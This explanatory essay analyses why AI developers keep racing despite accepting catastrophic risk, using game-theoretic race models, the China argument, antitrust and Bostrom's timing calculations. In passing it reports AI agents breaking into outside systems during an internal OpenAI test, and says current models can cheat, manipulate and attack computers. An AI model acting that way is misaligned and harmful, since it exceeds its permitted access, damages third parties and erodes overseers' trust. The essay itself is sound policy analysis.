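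None of this had led a major developer to announce a halt to training, but OpenAI stopped some of its work immediately after the breach. This is strong evidence that an incident can produce action when an accepted argument has not. The new requests resemble the old proposals, which suggests that the arguments still mattered. Kingdon's theory would predict this, since people who suddenly wanted a remedy could take up one that specialists had prepared. The resemblance isn't conclusive, because anyone who fears a race could easily think of slowing down together. The letter's concern with AI that builds better AI is a clearer sign of the arguments' influence, because nothing in the breach pointed to it.

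Capability growth makes the effects of incidents and arguments hard to separate. Stronger models were able to break into Hugging Face and were also speeding up AI research, so the same progress made incidents more likely and the arguments' premises easier to believe. Amodei's two reasons date from the same summer, and even he may not know whether either alone would have been enough.

Between April and early July, before the breach, rapid progress without a comparable public harm led to warnings, closer government involvement and a request for a pause mechanism, but no announced halt to training. OpenAI halted training after the breach, which suggests that the harm changed its conduct, though the models were also more capable by then, and that may also have contributed. Anthropic's November delay is ambiguous evidence too. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, but two months earlier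 he had named the July breach as one of his reasons for slowing down.

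## Why do developers keep racing if their leaders accept the risk?

The slowdowns of 2026 lasted weeks, and the companies kept developing more capable models. Their leaders say they would rather go slower. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was "very hard" to get an enforceable agreement for both sides to slow down.

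If they are right, the industry is in a racing equilibrium, in which every developer moves fast because none gains by slowing down alone. Several mathematical models describe how this could happen. They specify what each developer wants and knows, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can do better by changing only its own. Such a model can show that it is consistent to accept the risk and race anyway, but not that these incentives are why Amodei or Altman does so.

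### How a narrow lead makes the winner careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to develop the first powerful AI, and later work still builds on this model. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

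The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much a team dislikes losing to a rival. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the capabilities are public and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the second team to overtake it:

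1. If the second team lets the leader win at safety level s, it can expect s(1 − e).
2. To overtake, it must make up for its lower capability by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It can then expect almost s − Δ.
3. It therefore holds back as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by its rival's enmity, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.6, the rival would overtake, because it could expect a payoff of almost 0.4 by overtaking and only 0.3 by holding back. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

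The model reflects poorly on OpenAI's founding. Musk and Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AI first, and Musk feared what DeepMind would do with it. In the model, that fear counts as enmity, which makes a disaster more likely even if every team wants to avoid one.

Adding competitors usually raises the risk of disaster. If enmity is 1, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, and all capabilities are public, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. The risk is higher with five because the top two are likely to be closer in capability than if there were only two teams. The chances fall to 50 and 80 per cent if no team knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised that information increases the danger.

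That result would count against asking companies to be more open about their progress, but it assumes that even the smallest lead decides the race. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) model a race in which luck also affects who wins. Rivals who learn that they are close still cut corners on safety, but those who learn that they are far apart compete less. When luck matters enough, the second effect is larger and public information is often safer. In their model, the risk rises if the losers' systems can also cause a disaster, partly because teams that are behind tend to take fewer precautions.

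"Racing to the Precipice", by Armstrong and colleagues, assumes that someone always builds the AI. Its model can therefore explain why a worried company takes fewer safety precautions, but not why the company joins the race.

### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) offers an explanation based on a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, each firm shifts towards speed as more firms enter, and above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

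A catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", as Dziuda says in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

In an invented example, ten equal firms are racing to build AGI. Success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm, and the chance of catastrophe is 60 per cent. Even the firm that builds AGI can expect 40 − 60 = −20, so all ten would prefer that nobody built it. A firm that stays in the race has a one-in-ten chance of winning, so it can expect 4 − 60 = −56. If it leaves and the other nine carry on as before, it can expect −60. Leaving makes sense only if it would reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than four percentage points.

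Amodei's case for founding Anthropic depends on a similar quantity, the difference one company makes to the total risk. A leader who thinks this difference is tiny can believe that the industry is heading for disaster and still see no reason to leave.

The model also gives a reason to think companies may be sincere when they ask for regulation. A firm that cares only about profit might want a rule that slows everyone, because it would no longer have to sacrifice safety to keep up. Kayser-Bril, by contrast, treats warnings about extinction as a way to avoid rules. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to slower development, because its rivals then slow down too. Restricting resources such as computing power doesn't always help, however, because when there are few competitors, a firm with more resources may spend more on safety as well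 as speed.

### How much risk would make firms slow down?

Firms can also watch each other and respond. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose their development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety progresses at a fixed speed, g, which is below 1. Both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, but only when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the limit that safety progress has reached.

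A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability grows and shrink at a lower rate, β, as its rival's capability grows. The outcome then depends on the effective hazard, roughly the rate at which racing causes a disaster. The last column of the table uses invented numbers: α is 40 per cent a year at full speed, β is 20 per cent, and safety moves at half of full speed.

| Effective hazard | What the firms do | Example |
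|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Race | Below 10% a year |
| Between the two cutoffs | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other | 10% to 20% a year |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pace | Above 20% a year |

The cutoffs depend on how much profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down. A firm that slows from full speed to the speed of safety progress loses (1 − g)α. If its rival slows down too, it regains (1 − g)β, so firms will slow down together at a lower level of risk than either would need to slow down alone.

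Real estimates can fall in different rows of this table. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. A 10 per cent chance is about 1 per cent a year, and even 50 per cent is only about 7 per cent a year, still inside the racing region. A profit-seeking firm could believe there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade and still race. Williams's 70 per cent within three years is about 40 per cent a year, high enough for such firms to pace, or slow down, without any agreement. The cutoffs would change with other values of α, β and g, and would be lower for a leader who cared about other people's deaths, because the model counts only the firms' lost profits.

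The firms' starting position also matters. If capabilities are already far beyond what safety research can handle, the leading firm keeps racing even under the strategy that would otherwise lead to pacing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. This is discouraging if Pachocki is right that alignment can't support full-speed development for much longer.

Secrecy can also prevent pacing. If firms hide new models until they release them, one can speed up and build a lasting lead before its rival notices. At moderate levels of risk, pacing may survive a short delay in noticing but not a long one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting on internal models. Armstrong and his co-authors, by contrast, found openness dangerous because the teams in their model choose only once and so cannot reward a rival for holding back.

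*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, examines how trust affects a race in which a firm that stops can't start again. If each firm knows that the other is rational and sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, they may race until disaster strikes. They are certain to do so if each strongly suspects that the other would never stop. Faster monitoring doesn't always help, because when trust is moderate, it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

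### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing during the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule on how much of their computing power goes into improving capabilities, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6 per cent. This rule maximises the companies' joint payoff, so the result doesn't depend on their caring about anyone else.

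The difference comes from how much a month's delay must reduce risk before a company will accept it. Gan measures this by cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks over the whole period. Under the common rule, another month is worthwhile if it lowers this total by at least 0.0025. A racing company requires a reduction of about 0.083, or 33 times as much. Impatience for the payoff accounts for 0.0025 of this. Another 0.005 arises because each company counts only a third of the risk it creates, and the remaining 0.075 comes from the commercial advantage of arriving first.

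Many of these numbers are assumptions, as the next table sets out.

| Number | Origin |
|---|---|
| 18 months and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed | A scenario by the AI Futures Project |
| Racing companies put 50% of computing power into capability research and 5% into safety | Assumed |
| The prize for commercial leadership is half of the industry's final value | Assumed |
| How much an early arrival improves the odds of winning the prize | Fitted so that companies choose the assumed 50% |
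| How quickly safety research reduces the danger | Fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgement that regulation could cut the risk to about 40% |
| 69 months and a 6% chance of catastrophe | Calculated |

The 18 months is therefore an input to the model, and Gan presents the whole calibration as illustrative. The 69 months depends on a rule that nearly halts capability research, leaving it only 0.06 per cent of computing power. If the rule could extend the period by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would be 47 per cent. The model also omits from the companies' payoff the income they earn from customers along the way, and it ignores what the public would lose by waiting.

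If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 per cent instead of 75, the common rule still reduces it to about 4 per cent. Below a starting risk of about 12 per cent, however, no incentive to arrive first can make companies race at the assumed speed, because slower progress would expose them to danger for longer without enough benefit. The calibration is therefore not much use to a reader who thinks the risk at full speed is only 5 per cent.

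The benefit of delay also depends on the assumption that AI becomes safer with time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum support this assumption in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), arguing that when developers race, researchers have less time to study systems at each level of capability, so they can expect to know less about safety when the next level arrives. In Gan's model, if knowledge about safety did not improve with time, racing companies would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to.

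Gan also calculates what one company could achieve alone. If one of the three adopts the common rule's research share, its rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it applied to everyone, but 18 percentage points is large enough to give a company that put humanity's survival first a strong reason to accept the commercial loss. On these numbers, competition explains why a profit-seeking company keeps racing, but it is a weaker defence for a company that says its mission comes first.

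The model implies that the White House Accord will not slow the race, because the accord sets no limit on speed. This follows almost directly from Gan's assumptions, since the accord doesn't change any company's reward for arriving first. If the accord's audits made every company raise its safety spending from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power, racing companies in the model would also raise their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, taking computing power away from customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent under a common rule with the same safety spending. The model doesn't cover the possibility that an audit might uncover something alarming enough to make a company stop.

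### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust?

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Each side would have a reason to break any agreement, so someone would have to enforce it. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will too, so an agreement mainly has to provide that confidence. Hassabis's answer at Davos fits a trust dilemma, whereas Amodei's demand for enforcement suggests that he fears a prisoner's dilemma.

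*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, calculates how high the risk must be for the race to stop being a prisoner's dilemma. Winning is worth W, doom is a loss of D, and a builder fails to align its AI with probability p. If the rival pauses, pausing yields 0 and building yields (1 − p)W − pD, so building is worse once p exceeds W/(W + D). If the rival builds, building is still better, because doom is equally likely either way and the builder at least has a chance of winning. Above the threshold, then, each side does best by doing what the other does.

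The threshold is 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose to the rival, so fear of defeat can't turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. But a commenter points out that some leaders might hope AI will let them live almost indefinitely. If they valued winning as much as they feared doom, the threshold would be 50 per cent, and Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 per cent would leave them in a prisoner's dilemma.

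*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to states. It credits Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, among others, with moving the debate towards trust. They argued that a race to superintelligence makes both great-power war and loss of control more likely, so rational states should prefer mutual restraint.

Roussel et al. model two states that each choose to race or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. The states' choices depend mainly on how large the harm from losing control is relative to the benefit of winning safely. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with fairly little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, the formulas imply that both race if the harm is less than about 1.6 times the benefit. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times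 the benefit, each state pauses only if it expects the other to pause. Above 8.9 times, both pause whatever they expect.

A large lead changes which states race. Suppose that losing control is twice as bad as winning is good. Two equally matched states then face a trust dilemma. But if one state is far enough ahead to have an 88 per cent chance of winning when both follow the same strategy, it pauses and the weaker state races. The leader's advantage lets it be careful, while the weaker state sees racing as its only chance to catch up. A treaty would then have to give the weaker state some other reason to stop.

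The model makes pausing attractive, since a pause removes all the danger and a state that pauses can still win later. Two of the co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Still, the model refutes the claim that racing must always be in a state's interest.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In its model, two players are already in a race, and each expects its rival to deploy AI if it waits. A catastrophe would hit both players whoever caused it, so each expects the same harm from it whether it deploys or waits, and the harm cancels out of the decision. Making the catastrophe worse therefore deters no one and only widens the range of conditions in which players deploy AI at an expected loss, as in the example of the ten firms.

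The models differ mainly in what happens when one side waits. Tan is right that the size of the catastrophe is irrelevant if the rival goes ahead at the same level of risk, but it matters a great deal if the rival would wait too. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't deter developers from racing. OpenAI's response to the July breach is some evidence against this, although the company stopped only part of its work and released Astra within weeks.

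### Could a few leaders simply agree?

Katja Grace, a researcher who has long disputed the comparison of the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, asks what would stop Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei from agreeing on a pause. All four say that AI could be extremely dangerous. They are rich, powerful and used to doing difficult things, and one of them has been a team world champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. She thinks they could probably win over the other people they needed and work out how to police the agreement if they really tried.

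Later events have made her challenge harder to dismiss. After Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Altman, Hassabis and Musk all expressed support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Later that month, the companies the four men run or represent signed the White House Accord, which shows that they can reach a joint agreement quickly when they want to. The accord covered safety controls but left each company free to choose its own pace.

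Competition law is one obstacle. Agreements between rivals to produce less are suspect under American law, because cartels use them to raise prices, and an agreement to delay better models could look similar. Gan points to Department of Justice guidance that has officials weigh the benefits and harms of some joint research and standard-setting instead of condemning it outright. But it isn't clear that this would protect an agreement to slow down. The law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that even the accord's regular meetings about safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. Critics of pacing also worry that it would mainly protect the profits of companies already in the lead.

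Competition law gives leaders good reasons not to agree privately to slow down. But it doesn't prevent anyone from asking Congress to limit the pace of development for all companies or to grant an exemption that would let them coordinate. It therefore can't explain why companies have opposed binding rules that would also apply to their rivals.

Verification is a more basic problem. A company could slow its public releases while training faster in secret, and it would gain most from doing so when everyone else kept the agreement. Supporters of an international treaty argue that inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary civilian uses of AI. That is more plausible for a separate government programme than for companies that develop their most advanced models alongside commercial products. Evaluators embedded in a company would help, but only if they could see all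 of its computing power and rivals trusted them.

The four leaders may also have less freedom than Grace's question implies. Much of their power depends on investors who expect growth, and a board might replace a chief executive who gave up growth. Musk, who has more control over his companies, would be harder to remove. An agreement among the four would also leave out Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not sign the 2023 extinction statement, and would not bind anyone in China.

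### Would China pause?

The Trump administration cites China as its main reason for not pausing AI development. On 8 September 2026, according to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters".

Bessent's statement combines a prediction about China with a judgement about how bad losing would be. If the prediction is right, racing makes sense in both a trust dilemma and a prisoner's dilemma, because neither side wants to be the only one to stop. But officials in Beijing could make the same prediction about the United States. Each government would then race because it expected the other to, even if both would have kept an agreement.

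The evidence about China's intentions is mixed. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards building superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence the following month, and Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, used Wu's roadmap as an argument against stopping. The roadmap shows that at least one large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence. It doesn't show what the Chinese government would accept in a treaty, just as the similar plans of several American companies don't show what the American government would accept.

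Official statements suggest more concern. Chinese government frameworks have listed loss of control among the long-term risks of AI since 2024. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Xi Jinping mentioned the danger in a recent speech, but acknowledges that it is hard for outsiders to interpret this. Governments can warn about a danger while subsidising the industry that creates it, as the United States has done. None of this shows whether China would accept inspections in return for an American slowdown. Its response to a specific offer would be much better evidence than a company's roadmap or a leader's speech.

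Supporters of the argument from China also sometimes overstate it. Competition with China is a reason for the United States not to stop alone for long, but it doesn't require American companies to race each other as fast as they can. A common rule could slow them all down while using up only part of any lead over China. How much they could slow down depends on the size of the lead and how well they protect their models from theft. The administration held back two of Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days in June, so it evidently doesn't think that every delay would let China win.

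For some companies, China wasn't the original reason for racing either. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies Soares's book, notes that OpenAI's founders didn't give this reason at the start. Altman's 2015 email supports this, since it named Google as the rival. Competition with China could still be a good reason to race now, but it can't have caused the earlier decision.

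### What competition leaves unexplained

If competition were all that kept leaders from slowing down, they should welcome rules that bind everyone. Some do. Pachocki wants governments to make safety frameworks mandatory, and Amodei now wants a legal requirement to pace development. But competition explains some of their companies' conduct less well. OpenAI worked to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in several states, and Anthropic showed Congress a draft bill that would have let the government block a model only when the danger was imminent. A company trapped in a race might oppose a rule that was badly written or that burdened it more than its rivals, but it has less reason to oppose a common rule merely because it would be binding.

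Companies have also slowed down a little without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI halted some of its training after the July breach. Anthropic delayed its next model in November, and its share price rose. Competition evidently allows some restraint, although a few weeks' delay is a much smaller sacrifice than a long pause.

The If Anyone Builds It website argues that psychology explains the behaviour of most companies better than incentives do. AI researchers have grown used to risks that other engineers would find intolerable. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years, while Amodei has spoken calmly of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe for civilisation. Founders are unusually optimistic about their own plans, and people can repeat an argument about extinction without really imagining that their own families would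 die.

The website offers this last idea as a guess, and its examples of scientists who harmed themselves show only that such mistakes are possible. It also argues that building superintelligence would kill everyone, and people who believe that may find it hard to see how a well-informed person could choose to build it. The choice needs no special psychological explanation if a chief executive sincerely believes that careful development will probably succeed.

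Musk's statements support both accounts. In June 2025 he said he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realised it was happening whether he took part or not, and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator. The ten firms reason the same way. But he also said that even if AI turned out badly for humanity, he would like to be alive to see it happen, a motive that none of the models includes.

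The two explanations can be tested by how leaders respond to a proposed rule that would bind all their rivals and that outsiders could check. Leaders who race only because their rivals do would probably support it, even if it reduced their profits. Leaders who don't fully believe their own warnings, or who enjoy the race, would probably keep finding faults in it. The SAFE AI Act would come close to providing this test within the United States, because it would let the government limit how fast every American developer's capabilities grow.

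## What would a pause cost, and is it worth the price?

A leader might also think delay itself does harm, and so oppose a rule even if it binds all her rivals. People are dying of diseases that better AI might cure, and slowing every developer equally would not help them. If that harm is large enough, she can believe that AI might kill everyone and still have a good reason to keep developing it.

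A pause would cause three main kinds of loss, and different people would bear them. Benefits such as new medicines would arrive later, which is worst for people who will die before they come. A company or country that waits while others continue may lose its lead, which would hurt its shareholders or citizens. Investors who have paid for rapid growth would lose money, and some of that loss would spread to workers and suppliers. Adding these losses together would count some of them twice, because investors paid partly for the lead and the future medicines.

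### The go/no-go calculation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to persuade people that AI is dangerous, has also made the most detailed case for haste. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could prevent most causes of death, including ageing. If he is right, never building it would mean giving up the chance to prevent most of those deaths.

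His simplest model offers two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it:

1. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. This is roughly global life expectancy at birth, 73, minus the median age, which is a little over 30.
2. With it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate, people would live for about 1,400 more years on average.
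3. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 years.
4. This is more than 40 years as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If it also made life twice as good, the limit would rise to 67 per cent.

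In the model, 1,400 years of life are also exactly 35 times as valuable as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people value extra years this way, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Some of his later models therefore give each extra year less weight than the one before.

### How safety progress changes the answer

A government or company can also launch later, when the technology is safer. Suppose safety research cuts the remaining risk by the same percentage every year. Waiting then makes sense as long as the lower risk is worth more than the lives lost in the meantime. In Bostrom's model, the two balance when the risk has fallen to

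(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. The table applies this formula to four rates of progress. Its last column replaces Bostrom's value of m₀ with the world's actual death rate.

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch once risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Launch threshold with actual death rate |
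|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 40% |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years | 12% |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 6% |
| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years | 1% |

The longest waits are justified when safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast. Very slow progress means waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, while a few years are enough if progress is very fast. If the risk starts at 5 per cent, Carlsmith's original estimate, Bostrom's figures justify waiting only in the fastest of the four cases, and then for about seven months.

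The last column matters because Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its constant death rate of 1 in 40 implies that about 200 million of the world's eight billion people will die in the next year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent. The actual rate is lower because most people are far from old age. At that rate, a short delay is worthwhile at much lower levels of risk. The correction matters less for long delays, since today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages.

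Bostrom's other adjustments mostly change the length of the wait rather than the general pattern. The wait is longer if people are averse to risk and shorter if they hope for a much better life after the launch. It also depends on the person. Someone who is old, ill or very poor has less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one, whereas a healthy 20-year-old can wait for the launch to become safer.

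The assumption that safety research progresses steadily is doubtful. Until developers have built a system capable of becoming superintelligent, researchers can study only weaker ones. Once that system exists, they can test it directly and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom therefore assumes that progress will then be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and increasingly slow after that.

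On these assumptions, the best time to pause is after the system exists but before its full deployment, and the pause should often last months or a few years. In some of his scenarios, developers should even speed up to reach this productive stage sooner.

This plan requires developers to hold a finished system safely while they study it. The July breach at OpenAI is a reason to doubt they can, because the agents did their damage during an internal test. Developers would also have to stop when the system was most valuable to them and rivals were close behind. Bostrom acknowledges that a leader could pause alone only until a competitor caught up, and that current leads last only a few months.

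### Whose lives are at stake?

Bostrom writes in a footnote that the probability of doom can also mean the expected share of humanity that dies. Critics have used this to restate his first result. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each. The average would rise from 40 years to 42, so the same calculation would approve the launch, though most people would call it mass murder. The critics add that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think a 97 per cent chance of extinction is worse than this, since the surviving 3 per cent could have descendants.

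Bostrom replies that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He built the later models because the simple one leaves out so much. He also thinks that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. And egalitarians may object that a lottery, though it gives everyone an equal chance, leaves a few people with enormously long lives and everyone else dead.

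These replies only partly succeed. Bostrom is right that his paper doesn't recommend accepting a 97 per cent risk, but the later models face a milder version of the same objection. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and progress of 5 per cent a year, his formula implies launching at a risk of 32 per cent, which under the formula is equivalent to killing about a third of humanity for certain. The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die may help justify a government's decision not to ban AI, but it does much less to justify a company's decision to build and launch the system itself.

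Another objection is that the calculation ignores everyone not yet born. Bostrom excludes them deliberately and says he would not endorse this perspective as a complete moral view. He thinks it is still worth studying as part of a broader one, and points out that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people in the distant future. His earlier work counted future people and showed that even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely.

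His defence shows that the analysis is legitimate, but not that it can settle what to do. Many people alive now want humanity to continue after their deaths, and that wish has no weight in the model. Bostrom considers concern for relatives but argues that it roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while adult children may want an earlier one for their parents.

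In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström repeats his demand for majority consent and points out that Bostrom never mentions it. He suspects that most people would reject even a 1 per cent risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. He thinks imposing the gamble on them anyway, based on a calculation that it is good for them, would be paternalism. He also holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this perspective first and leaving future generations for later.

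Häggström cites no survey for his guess about public opinion, so it may be wrong. Bostrom takes his main figure for risk aversion from studies in health economics, but people may think differently about a gamble with everyone's lives than about their own medical treatment. A vote would also create a conflict, because a healthy majority could decide to wait while a dying minority lost its only chance of survival. That is a familiar problem with majority rule, and it hardly justifies leaving the decision to a few companies.

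Bostrom says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. Still, they are useful for showing that if superintelligence could save lives, many people it could have saved would die during a long delay. Advocates of a pause, who sometimes overlook this, therefore need to explain what the extra time would achieve.

### What researchers would do with the time

Amodei has personal reasons to want AI's benefits soon. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He still wants to slow down, because he believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

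He thinks 2023's models were too weak to justify a slowdown, and compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can cheat, manipulate and attack computers, so researchers can observe these failures and test remedies. He says the public also needs time to decide how society should use the technology.

The comparison with bacteria supports Bostrom's view that extra time is more useful later, but only for technical research. The 2023 open letter also proposed using a pause to write shared safety rules and set up outside audits, which didn't require a more capable model. The argument can also justify postponing a pause indefinitely, because if researchers will always learn more from next year's models than from this year's, there will always be a reason to build them before slowing down.

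The AI Futures Project thinks Amodei is too optimistic about how much time researchers need. According to Lifland, the group believes making the risk very small would take many years, even if AI helps with the research. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

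The disagreement is about how quickly safety research reduces risk (r in Bostrom's formula). Nobody has measured this rate, so a confident prediction that two years will be enough, or that ten will be needed, is a judgement about research that hasn't happened yet.

### What a month of delay is worth

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calculates how the value of a delay changes as AI improves. It uses much the same scenario as Gan's model of racing companies, with 18 months of development at full speed and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

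Some of the danger comes from developing a stronger model, and the rest comes from simply running the current one. A pause stops the first kind of danger but not the second. The value of another month of waiting is therefore

(knowledge gained × danger still ahead) − danger of running the current model for a month

At the start of the 18 months, the remaining cumulative hazard is 1.386. A month of ordinary safety research reduces all later hazard at a rate of 0.086, while running the current, fairly weak model adds only 0.002. The month therefore reduces cumulative hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points, from 75 to 72 per cent.

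The value of waiting falls as development continues and becomes negative shortly before the end of month 16. Waiting then adds more danger than it removes, because the current model is dangerous to run and little development is left for new knowledge to make safer. If the company moves its capability researchers' computing power into safety research during the pause, waiting is worth more and remains useful until month 16.7. If it gives all of its computing power to customers instead, waiting stops being useful at month 14.8.

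This seems to contradict Bostrom, who favours a late pause. They differ partly because Gan counts the danger of running an advanced model inside a company, whereas Bostrom's main danger comes at launch. They also make different assumptions about research. In Gan's basic scenario, safety research is equally productive throughout, and lessons from weak models apply fully to strong ones. The table shows how the best time for a 12-month pause changes when Gan relaxes these assumptions. During the pause, the company moves its computing power from capability work to safety work.

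| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start the pause | Fall in chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 60 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 48 points |

A much later pause is best only if stronger models make research more productive and early lessons also lose much of their value. Even then, waiting until month 9 is only about 3 points better than pausing immediately. In Gan's scenario, someone unsure which assumptions are right would therefore lose little by pausing early, whereas pausing too late could be useless or harmful.

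These figures rest on the same AI Futures Project judgements as Gan's racing model, so they are not forecasts. If research were much less productive than assumed, a pause would achieve much less.

Extending Gan's formula helps to reconcile Amodei's year or two with the AI Futures Project's many years. With ordinary safety spending, an early pause would have to last nearly four years to reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 5 per cent. If the company moved the computing power it uses for improving capabilities into safety research, the pause would have to last about 19 months. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about what companies would do during a pause and how much risk should remain at the end.

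Gan also examines a plan in which a company puts all of its computing power into safety research before developing AI at the usual pace. In the cheapest version that keeps the monthly risk below a fixed ceiling, the research stage lasts 7.5 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent. Customers lose about half the value of the services they would have received over two years, but only 4.1 per cent over five years, because the improved services eventually arrive.

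### How long can a leader wait?

The second drawback of delay, a lost lead, affects companies and countries differently. If Anthropic paused and its customers moved to OpenAI, Anthropic's shareholders and staff would lose money, but the customers would still have AI. The public would be worse off mainly if the new leader was less careful, so a company that considers itself unusually responsible tends to see its own lead as good for the public.

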